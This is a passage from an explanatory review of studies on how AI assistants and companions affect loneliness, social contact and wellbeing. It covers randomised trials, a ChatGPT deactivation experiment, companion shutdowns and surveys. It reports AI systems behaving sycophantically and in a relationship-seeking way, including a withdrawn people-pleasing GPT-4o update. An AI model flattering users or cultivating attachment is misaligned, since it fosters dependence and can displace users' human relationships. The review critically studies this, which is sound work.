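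This estimate is uncertain, because the reported one-sided p-value of 0.025 implies a plausible range from no extra cases to about one in every 12 people. The estimated harm was greater, at one extra case in every 11 people, when the researchers compared people who had both a friendly model and personal topics with people who had neither. That combination is closer to how people use AI companions. But "harm" here means a pattern in people's ratings, and nobody has shown that those who fit it later suffered.

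Some of the paper's other comparisons are weaker because they are between the two trials. The researchers randomised dose, topic and memory within each trial, but didn't randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one. People in the month-long trial were twice as likely to say goodbye and keener on future AI companionship. Those who debated policy for a month also had better emotional health than people who had a single session, by 0.09 SD, while those who discussed personal matters were no better or worse off. From this, Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations with AI may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. But people who sign up for a daily task may differ from those who sign up for a single session, and some who disliked the daily task will have dropped out.

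### A month of ChatGPT by text or voice

Voice is another way to make an assistant feel more like company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint MIT and OpenAI trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. An OpenAI paper by Phang and colleagues also covers the trial, alongside an analysis of ChatGPT records.

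The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use.

The March 2025 version of the paper reported that voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. The trial is therefore no longer evidence that voice helps or harms lonely people, although articles from spring 2025 may still describe the original result.

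Both the chatbot and its users behaved differently across groups, so the conditions did change the conversations. But with about 327 people in each group (text, neutral voice and engaging voice), the trial could easily have missed an effect much below 0.2 SD, which is about the size of the satisfaction effect in Ibrahim's trial. Its finding of "no significant effects" is therefore compatible with small benefits or harms.

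In the revised paper, people who chose to use ChatGPT more still had consistently worse outcomes at the end, whatever their group. The trial can't show that heavier use caused this, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it. It leaves open the possibility, which Fortune (2025) raised when the first version appeared, that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier".

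Suppose Priya and Tom are both in the text group. In the second week, Priya's boyfriend moves out, and she starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour every night. Tom has just joined a football team and rarely uses it. At the end of the month, Priya is lonelier than Tom and has used ChatGPT far more, but her loneliness began before her heavy use. ChatGPT may have made it worse, made no difference or helped her cope. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't show which, because the break-up happened later.

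People who trusted ChatGPT more and felt more drawn to it were also more dependent on it, but this finding has the same problem. Trust may lead to dependence, or people who already depend on a chatbot may convince themselves that they can trust it. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

### Comparing the four projects

| Project | Model | What researchers varied | Duration | Main outcome |
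|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng's team | A custom model in the live chats | Agreement or criticism | One reply, or one chat of eight turns | Agreement made people surer they were right and less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest trial | GPT-4o | Agreeable, neutral or challenging replies | 12 chats in three weeks | Agreement slightly lowered social satisfaction, with no change in social time |
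| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | Llama 3.1 70B | Five doses of relationship-seeking | Weekday chats for four weeks | Appeal faded, attachment grew and health didn't change |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Four weeks | No significant effect of assigned condition |

The clearest effects came from the shortest experiments and concerned a single quarrel that people had just been discussing. In the three longer trials, the warmer or more agreeable versions had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional wellbeing. Loneliness is much harder to change than someone's view of one argument, because it depends on their job, health, family and much else. These results weaken both the prediction that a friendly chatbot will make its users miserable within a month and the prediction that it will cure their loneliness.

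These results don't show that warm or agreeable assistants are harmless, for two reasons. First, the trials compared versions of an assistant with one another. If daily chat with any version, cold or warm, equally displaces phone calls to friends, the groups will look alike even though all of them have lost something. Second, participants in the Kirk trial were members of the public who used the assistant for only five to ten minutes on weekdays. The results may not apply to someone who talks to a companion for three hours a night, and researchers could hardly assign people to do that.

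The trials also had different results on whether the appeal lasts. In Kirk's trial, people felt less understood by the model each week, especially by the friendlier versions. In Ibrahim's, they felt slightly more understood as the sessions went on, and the increase was steeper with the agreeable assistant, even though it remembered nothing from one chat to the next. This may be because the models differed and half of Kirk's participants were debating policy, which gives people little chance to feel understood. The traits themselves may also matter, since people may tire of a chatbot's claims about its feelings after a fortnight but take longer to tire of hearing that they handled things well.

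If so, companies could partly correct for relationship-seeking by asking users to rate the assistant after a month instead of after one reply. This would do less to reduce sycophancy, because users would still rate an agreeable assistant highly after weeks of use.

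## What happens when people stop using an assistant

The trials that gave people an assistant lasted at most a few weeks. A woman who has used ChatGPT every day for two years may have changed in ways that take longer than a month to develop. For example, she may no longer ask a colleague how to word an awkward email, and he may no longer stop for a chat. To study habits like hers, researchers can run a deactivation experiment, in which they pay randomly chosen users to stop using a technology for a time.

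### Taking a technology away

A deactivation experiment shows how people who have built routines around an assistant would live without it now, whereas an experiment with new users shows how an assistant affects people who still have their old habits. Dora Zhao, who led the main deactivation experiment on AI assistants, said her team chose this design because assistants were already common and they wanted to study sustained use (Dolan, 2026, *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*). People who have never used an assistant will also become harder to find.

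A short break from an assistant is an imperfect guide to the effects of long use. It may understate the harm, because it can't revive a friendship that lapsed a year ago. It may also overstate the harm, because someone whose evenings are suddenly free may call friends in the first two weeks but stop by the second month.

Social media trials suggest how large such effects tend to be. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 American election. Some stayed off for six weeks and the others for only the first week. Compared with the one-week break, the six-week break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram, though the Instagram result was not significant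 after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. By comparison, psychological treatments and programmes have an average effect of about 0.27 SD.

Phone records from these trials showed that Instagram users moved all the time they had saved to other apps, and Facebook users moved about three quarters of it. A deactivation experiment therefore compares using a product with whatever people do instead, which may be using a similar product.

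### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues used the same design in May to July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Most (84.4%) used it mainly for productivity. The researchers asked 306 participants to avoid all AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to avoid them for one day. Because everyone gave up AI for a while, participants were less likely to guess what the researchers expected of them.

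A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered five surveys during the study period, along with shorter daily questions about their mood, work and company. They answered a final survey two weeks later, when they were free to use AI again.

| Outcome, two-week group compared with one-day group | During the two weeks | Two weeks after the break |
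|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower | 0.16 SD lower |
| How often they saw people in person | 0.18 SD higher | Not measured |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 SD higher, just short of significance | Not measured |
| Mood and general wellbeing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Competence | No significant difference | 0.18 SD higher |
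| Autonomy | No significant difference | 0.18 SD higher |

In the daily surveys, the two-week group also reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over time. The gap in time spent socialising widened too, although the average difference was not significant. Working hours didn't change measurably, so people don't seem to have worked longer days as a result of the extra contact. The surveys didn't measure how much work they got done.

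The effects of stopping ChatGPT are small and confined to people's social lives. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues found almost the reverse when they paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Those people became more satisfied with life (by 0.12 SD) and less anxious and depressed (by about 0.1 SD each), but their loneliness hardly changed (0.03 SD), even though they spent more time with friends and family. The difference would make sense if ChatGPT's main effect is to replace human company, whereas Facebook mainly upsets people. But the plausible ranges for loneliness in the two trials overlap, so the true effects on loneliness could be the same.

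People who took the break were less lonely than the control group, and the gap was wider at follow-up than during the break, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew. The late gains in competence and autonomy are harder to explain. If people had felt more capable because they were writing their own reports again, the gain should have appeared during the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these needs change slowly. Another possibility is that people felt more in control when they went back to ChatGPT knowing they could manage without it. The gains may also be due to chance, since the autonomy result was right on the threshold of significance after correction for multiple tests. Zhao and colleagues don't report a gain in relatedness, the need one would most expect to benefit from more company.

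### Asking a person instead

Participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, yet giving it up made them less lonely. Zhao and colleagues propose that this is because practical questions often start social contact. Someone who wants to use up half a cabbage can get a good answer from ChatGPT in seconds. If he rings his mother instead, the recipe may be no better, but he also hears about her knee and she asks when he is coming to visit. Other research suggests that even brief exchanges with strangers can help people feel that they belong.

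This kind of displacement doesn't depend on the assistant flattering him or seeming affectionate. A blunt assistant that gave correct answers and never claimed to have feelings would replace the call to his mother just as well, and perhaps better, because he would trust it more. Companies could remove all sycophancy and relationship-seeking from their assistants without solving this problem.

Participants' own accounts give the idea some support. When the two-week group described how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of responses mentioned improvements, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions. Only 7.7%, or about 20 people, explicitly mentioned asking other people for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. Others said they had more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or felt more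 present in conversation (8.5%). So asking people for help may be only part of the explanation, and some of the benefit may come from spending less time on screens.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the step was participants' social lives one week into the break:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

In this formula, *a* is the effect of the break on, say, social satisfaction after one week, and *b* is how strongly that satisfaction predicts loneliness at the end, after adjusting for people's starting levels. The indirect effect was −0.054 SD through social satisfaction and −0.025 SD through time spent socialising, roughly a half and a quarter of the total effect on loneliness. The two estimates come from separate models and overlap, so they can't be added together.

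The weak point is *b*, because the researchers randomly assigned the break but not how satisfied people were with their social lives. Someone who met a new partner in the first week would be more satisfied by the middle of the study and less lonely at the end, whether or not they used ChatGPT. The analysis was also exploratory, and the plausible range for the time spent socialising estimate almost reaches zero. The results fit the proposed mechanism but don't establish it.

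The benefit of a break was unrelated to how much time people usually spent on AI each day. If assistants displace human contact by taking up time, heavier users should have benefited more. The benefit was larger, however, for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants become more embedded in people's routines over the years. That is plausible, because one question a day is enough to replace a daily chat with a colleague. But people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways, such as their jobs.

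### How far to trust the result

In the main study, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, but only 74.3% of the one-day control group did, probably because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. This could bias the comparison if the people who dropped out fared differently from those who stayed. For example, if some control participants stopped answering the surveys because they had become busy with friends, those who remained would make the control group look lonelier than it was.

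By a rough calculation, the control group is missing about one in seven of the participants it would have kept if its dropout rate had matched the other group's. Dropout could explain the whole effect only if these missing participants' loneliness had fallen about 0.7 SD more than that of the controls who stayed, which is unlikely. But a difference of only 0.1 SD would make the result statistically insignificant. Reweighting the data to account for dropout gave similar estimates, though weighting can only correct for measured characteristics. By the follow-up, about a third of the control group was missing.

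The participants were also unusual, because they belonged to a paid survey website and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who couldn't do their jobs without it, or who relied on it to cope at night, probably declined. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how stopping would affect the most dependent users, who might benefit the most or suffer the most.

Participants reported all the outcomes themselves, and people who have gone without something for two weeks may want to believe it did them good. But if that fully explained the results, they should also have reported better moods, and they didn't. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the control group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference between the groups was not significant. Either the records were too noisy to show a real change, or people overestimated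 how much they had changed.

The block was incomplete because the extension worked only in Chrome. It could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone, but the study relied on people to be honest about using other assistants' phone apps. Of those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to their break. Cheating would usually shrink the measured effect, so the true effect of a complete break could be larger.

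The team designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the size of the effect it found on loneliness. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, its significant results tend to be overestimates, because samples that show a smaller effect don't reach significance. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by analysing all the surveys together instead of comparing only the first and last, but the planned comparison gave similar estimates. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the analysis, and the result is not favourable to its product.

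The finding is more believable because it fits the French trial, in which adding a daily personal conversation with AI made people lonelier and reduced the time they spent with others. The two trials covered different uses of AI and have different serious weaknesses. A larger trial with equal dropout across groups would be needed to show whether the effect of stopping is 0.1 SD or close to zero.

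### When a company changes the companion

Users of AI companions have sometimes lost them without warning, unlike Zhao's participants, who chose to stop, knew when they could start again and were paid. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

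*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the update, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 and 141. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. A later Replika update produced no such rise.

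This is good evidence that the change upset people on the forums. But the total number of posts roughly quadrupled, so many of the people posting in February may not have posted in January, and upset users had more reason to write. Some had also lost a feature they had paid for, and anger about that isn't necessarily grief.

To separate grief from annoyance, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing their favourite app or car. Losing Replika therefore seems to differ in kind from losing a useful product. But these were predictions by members of Replika's official online communities, who are probably more attached than most users.

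Users can become similarly attached to general-purpose assistants. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but that some had become attached to its people-pleasing style. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model for themselves.

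OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. Some of the model's defenders may have missed the validation, while others had lost a writing tool they knew well. An analysis of the campaign to keep GPT-4o found both practical reliance on the model and attachment to it as an irreplaceable companion.

### Thirty disruptions

The Replika and GPT-4o cases became famous because people protested. To look for a broader pattern, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases, on 19 platforms, in which a company changed or ended people's access to an AI companion. Half involved safety or regulation, as when Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Most of the others had commercial causes. For example, the company behind Moxie, a robot for children, closed after it failed to raise money.

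For 19 of these events, the researchers had enough data to analyse Reddit forums about the products, with over seven million posts and comments in total. Software estimated what share of each day's messages expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and separately scored the language of grief. The researchers then modelled each forum from 90 days before the event to 14 days after it:

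expected level = usual level + earlier trend + changes on comparison forums + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards

The comparison forums, which covered films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, helped account for outside events that might upset everyone at once. The jump is the main estimate of the disruption's effect.

For an average event, the odds of a message expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. That last increase would raise the share of messages the software classed as suicidal from 2% to about 2.2%, for example, though its plausible range just includes no change. There was no clear average rise in loneliness or depression.

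The kind of disruption mattered more. When a change removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play a romance, the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than in other cases, and for loneliness it was 35% larger. Where companies offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations, the increase in loneliness was 49% larger. These comparisons rest on only 19 events, and companies that offer help may differ in other ways.

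The results describe forums, and a forum's average can change because different people are posting. The software may also misclassify posts about loss. It was right about 90% of the time in earlier tests, but that still allows many false alarms when genuine cases are rare. A complaint that a company has "killed" someone's companion could easily cause one. The researchers included an event only if there was a documented negative reaction to it, except where users lost access entirely, so the list leaves out changes that nobody minded.

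### Why grief doesn't settle the matter

Together, these cases leave little doubt that some people are strongly attached to AI companions. But missing a companion badly doesn't show whether it was good for the user or the user was addicted to it, because people grieve for good friends and also suffer when they give up cigarettes.

To judge whether an AI companion was good for someone, we would need to know how they would have fared without it. Distress just after losing it shows only that they feel worse than they did the week before. The invented scores below, from 0 to 10, show how two people could react the same way for opposite reasons.

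| | Before the companion | With it | A week after losing it | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Neil | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Two hypothetical users, Joan and Neil, both drop three points in wellbeing when the company behind their AI companion closes. Joan was housebound, and the companion made her days better while it lasted. Neil had stopped seeing his friends and got back in touch with them once the companion was gone. Their Reddit posts might look the same in the week after the closure. Do and colleagues stopped measuring after 14 days, so we can't use their study to distinguish users like Joan from users like Neil.

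Attachment can also grow while enjoyment fades, as happened to some people in Kirk's trial. Using an assistant may leave people worse off even if they aren't attached to it. When Zhao's participants gave up ChatGPT, their mood did not measurably fall, and they became slightly less lonely. That trial is weak evidence about people who use companions for hours a day, and the evidence on whether Character.AI displaces their other relationships comes from surveys instead.

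A company may draw the wrong lesson from complaints about the removal of an old model, because the complaints come from the people who most want it back. Users who are relieved to be rid of it have no reason to complain. Replika and OpenAI both restored what they had removed. Doing so may have been kind to people in distress, but a company optimising for attachment would do the same.

Even if an AI companion is bad for someone, taking it away overnight can do further harm. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached to it. So a company that decides its companion is harming users still has reason to give them notice, a copy of their conversations and time to say goodbye.

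## Surveys that follow users over months

Researchers can use surveys to follow ordinary users for a year without asking anyone to start or stop using an assistant, and can include the very heavy users whom trials leave out. But people choose how much they chat, so differences between heavy and light users may have other causes, as in Fang's ChatGPT trial.

### What a second survey adds

A single survey can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. By questioning the same people again some months later, researchers can check which came first, with an equation such as this:

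later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use + other factors

The first term accounts for lonely people's tendency to stay lonely. If *b* is positive, then of two people equally lonely in January, the one who used chatbots more was typically lonelier in May. Researchers can then swap the two measures to see whether loneliness also predicts later use, since both may be true.

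The order of events still doesn't prove that one caused the other. Say Marek starts working nights in January. He starts chatting with a companion app during his breaks, and by May he is lonely because he has drifted away from his friends, who are awake while he sleeps. His chatbot use came before his loneliness, but the night shifts caused both. Researchers can adjust for job changes, but only if they asked about them.

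### A year of social chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 26% to 30% of participants in each survey had used chatbots socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship.

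The researchers measured loneliness in two ways, which gave different answers.

| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, isolated people went on to use chatbots more | Yes, people who used chatbots more went on to feel more isolated |
| Social connection (a broader measure) | Yes, less connected people went on to use chatbots more | No significant effect |

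Both measures support the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier comes from a single question. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change. That is plausible, but the same results could appear if the effect on isolation were a fluke. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

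The researchers tried to rule out some other causes by asking about major events such as moving house, breaking up with a partner or becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, people felt less connected four months after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the results. Night shifts like Marek's could still explain them if the surveys didn't ask about shift work. Dropout is another concern, because only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

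### Companionship on Character.AI

Folk and Dunn studied the general public, most of whom don't use chatbots socially. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a companion product where users chat with invented characters. Their paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. They ran the survey only once, but 237 participants also donated their chats, which contained more than 460,000 messages.

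Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. Some of these conversations may have been romantic stories that users enjoyed as fiction, so the true share of people seeking company is probably between 11.8% and 92.9%.

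People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were slightly more likely to give companionship as their main reason. A social network one standard deviation smaller was associated with an increase of about three percentage points. Companionship users had lower wellbeing than people with other main reasons, by 0.48 points on the thriving inventory, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. That difference is larger than most of the effects in the trials, perhaps because long use of a companion does more harm than a few weeks with an assistant, or because unhappy people are more likely to seek a companion.

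The gap was wider among companionship users who disclosed more about themselves, at least when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason for using the chatbot. Of the highly personal conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People who write about such things are usually suffering already, so the disclosure may be a sign of low wellbeing rather than a cause of it.

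Intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. However, the intensity questionnaire also covered pride in using chatbots, so it partly measured enthusiasm. The association disappeared in the analysis based on donated chats.

If companions made up for missing friends, companionship use should have looked less harmful among isolated people. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this. But their results for intensity are more favourable to chatbots than their own interpretation suggests. Leaving out age and other characteristics, their estimate was:

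wellbeing = 0.25 × intensity + 0.51 × network size − 0.11 × intensity × network size

Intensity and network size are measured in standard deviations from the average. Each extra standard deviation of intensity goes with 0.36 points more wellbeing (0.25 + 0.11) for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 points more (0.25 − 0.11) for someone whose network is one standard deviation above. The researchers interpret this as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of friendship, but the result fits equally well with chatbots helping isolated people the most.

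Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), misleadingly reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. These users were worse off than people with many friends, but the estimate implies they were better off than equally isolated people who used chatbots less.

### Character.AI users a year later

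*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the others had left Prolific, the website that recruited them. At the start, those who returned were lighter users and had lower wellbeing than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully make up for losing nearly two thirds of the participants.

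Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described their chatbot relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used Character.AI more intensively at the start were also more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their original reasons for using it. Some users therefore seem to start using chatbots for companionship without having intended to.

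Use at the start didn't directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and current use. Current use did go with lower current wellbeing. To test whether displacement could explain this, they asked how much time people spent with others in person and multiplied two links:

link from use to contact × link from contact to wellbeing = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

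People whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a drop in wellbeing of 0.024 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The difference in time with people would account for a wellbeing gap of only about 0.1 standard deviations between a very light and a very heavy user, four standard deviations apart in intensity.

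Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that lower in-person contact mainly explained the links between chatbot use and wellbeing. After they accounted for contact, a link of −0.06 remained between intensity of use and wellbeing. This remaining link wasn't statistically significant, but it was more than twice the size of the path through contact, so on these estimates contact explains less than a third of the total link.

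Another problem is that the researchers measured contact only in the second survey, at the same time as wellbeing. Someone who became depressed in the months before that survey might go out less, chat more and report lower wellbeing, even if the chatbot caused none of these changes. A stronger test would measure chatbot use first, contact some months later and wellbeing later still.

Zhao's deactivation trial gives the displacement theory better support, since people saw others more often when they gave up AI assistants. But those people used ChatGPT mostly for work. The Character.AI survey shows only a similar but faint pattern among users of a companion product.

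### Who feels that their needs are met

Averages can hide the fact that some people get a great deal from a chatbot while others get nothing. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI socially, three quarters of whom used general-purpose assistants. They sorted people into five groups by how useful and enriching they found the AI, how close they felt to it, how far they thought it had feelings, and how far they saw it as part of themselves.

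| Group | Share of users | Relatedness through the AI (1–7) | Loneliness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |

The groups accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The questionnaires would tend to produce such a gap because the relatedness questions asked how much interacting with the AI affected people's feelings of closeness, and the researchers had already grouped people partly by how bonded they felt to it. The loneliness questions were about life in general. The gap therefore does not by itself show that AI gave people a sense of closeness without changing much else in their lives.

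The most bonded users were also the least lonely, contrary to the stereotype of the isolated person in love with a chatbot. They found the AI more useful than any other group did, but they didn't firmly believe it had feelings, rating it 3.94 out of 7 on that measure, just below the midpoint. However, the group had only about 30 people, and a one-off survey of current users leaves out everyone who tried a companion, felt worse and quit.

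How much people use chatbots seems to predict little about who benefits. Average weekly hours didn't significantly predict relatedness or loneliness in this survey. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes similarly found that use didn't directly predict loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Personality, the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors.

### Early signs of problematic use

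*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up on a five-week experiment from 2024. Some participants had been asked to discuss social and emotional matters with an assistant for at least ten minutes a day, while the others had carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the original 149 answered another survey. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, dependence or problematic use, which means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. With so few people, though, the survey would probably have missed a difference much smaller than half a standard deviation.

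People who were keener to use AI in 2024, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, had higher scores for problematic use a year later. In one analysis, using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of this link, while frequency of use accounted for 18%. Suh and colleagues conclude that companies should watch for a drift towards emotional use instead of just counting hours.

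That advice goes further than the evidence. The problematic-use questionnaire includes questions about turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will score higher almost by definition. The researchers also measured problematic use only once, so some participants may already have had the same difficulties in 2024. Few had serious difficulties. The average score was 1.62 out of 5 and only seven people scored above the midpoint, so the study mostly compares people who have no problem with people who have a slight one.

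### Addiction, attachment or heavy use

Researchers disagree about what to call these difficulties. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that many used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Some used the terms for compulsive use, others for an emotional bond, and others for handing over one's thinking to a machine. One study of "problematic use" was about students cheating. Results from studies this different can't simply be combined.

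Those who favour the term "addiction" point to people who can't cut down or who become distressed without access. After Replika removed erotic role-play, users felt grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares to withdrawal, although grief alone doesn't show addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction. According to Suh and colleagues' summary of such critiques, researchers shouldn't treat heavy use as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to daily life.

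The questionnaires often fail to separate dependence from ordinary use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. With a share that high, the questionnaire is probably counting a lot of ordinary use as dependence. Research on social media has the same problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (Maurage and Billieux, 2026) found that some questions on such scales were weakly linked to psychological and sleep problems, while others had almost no link and seemed to reflect harmless involvement.

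The choice of questions can therefore determine what a study measures. Suh and colleagues left out two questions from the original questionnaire, on irritability without access and on failed attempts to cut down, because another part of their survey covered similar topics. They added one on becoming fully absorbed. People can also become fully absorbed in a hobby such as playing the piano, so that question measures loss of control less well than the two it replaced.

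"Attachment" is a more neutral word, because people can be attached to things that are good for them. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes that a bond with an AI becomes a concern only when someone can't adapt to changes in it and this leads to lasting distress or disrupts their daily life. This criterion avoids treating every close bond as an illness, though it is not an established diagnosis.

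The two words suit different people. "Addiction" may fit Ines, who opens her companion app thirty times a day, no longer enjoys it and has twice been late for work because of it. Paul is simply attached. He talks to his companion for an hour every evening, looks forward to it, sleeps well and sees his daughter on Sundays. Yet he might have joined the bowls club if his evenings had been emptier. A questionnaire about loss of control would not detect this, because he could stop whenever he liked. One newer attachment scale, which the same editorial describes, measures whether AI interaction replaces human contact, but Paul can report only the company he knows he has given up.

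## Records of real conversations and reports of serious harm

Surveys don't record what an assistant wrote, and people may not remember it accurately. Companies have the conversations, and some have published analyses of them. Lawyers and a few researchers also have chat logs from people who came to serious harm. These logs cover only a few people, but in much more detail than the company records, which cover millions.

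### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues used a language model to analyse over three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. The model first checked each conversation for broad signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. If it found any, it answered narrower questions, such as whether the user had expressed affection or the assistant had called the user "honey". It gave about 36 million answers in all.

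The three million conversations came from people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets them talk to ChatGPT aloud. Some were heavy users, who were among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day in late 2024, and the rest were a random sample of voice users. The conversations are therefore not typical of ChatGPT use. In a separate comparison of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text.

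Even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users the researchers studied, who spoke mostly English, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. The typical user showed most signs of emotional conversation rarely or never, often in less than 1% of conversations. In the top tenth of users the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average hides this pattern. If nine people each have one affectionate conversation in a hundred and a tenth person has fifty, the average is 5.9%, well above the rate for the nine and far below the rate for the tenth.

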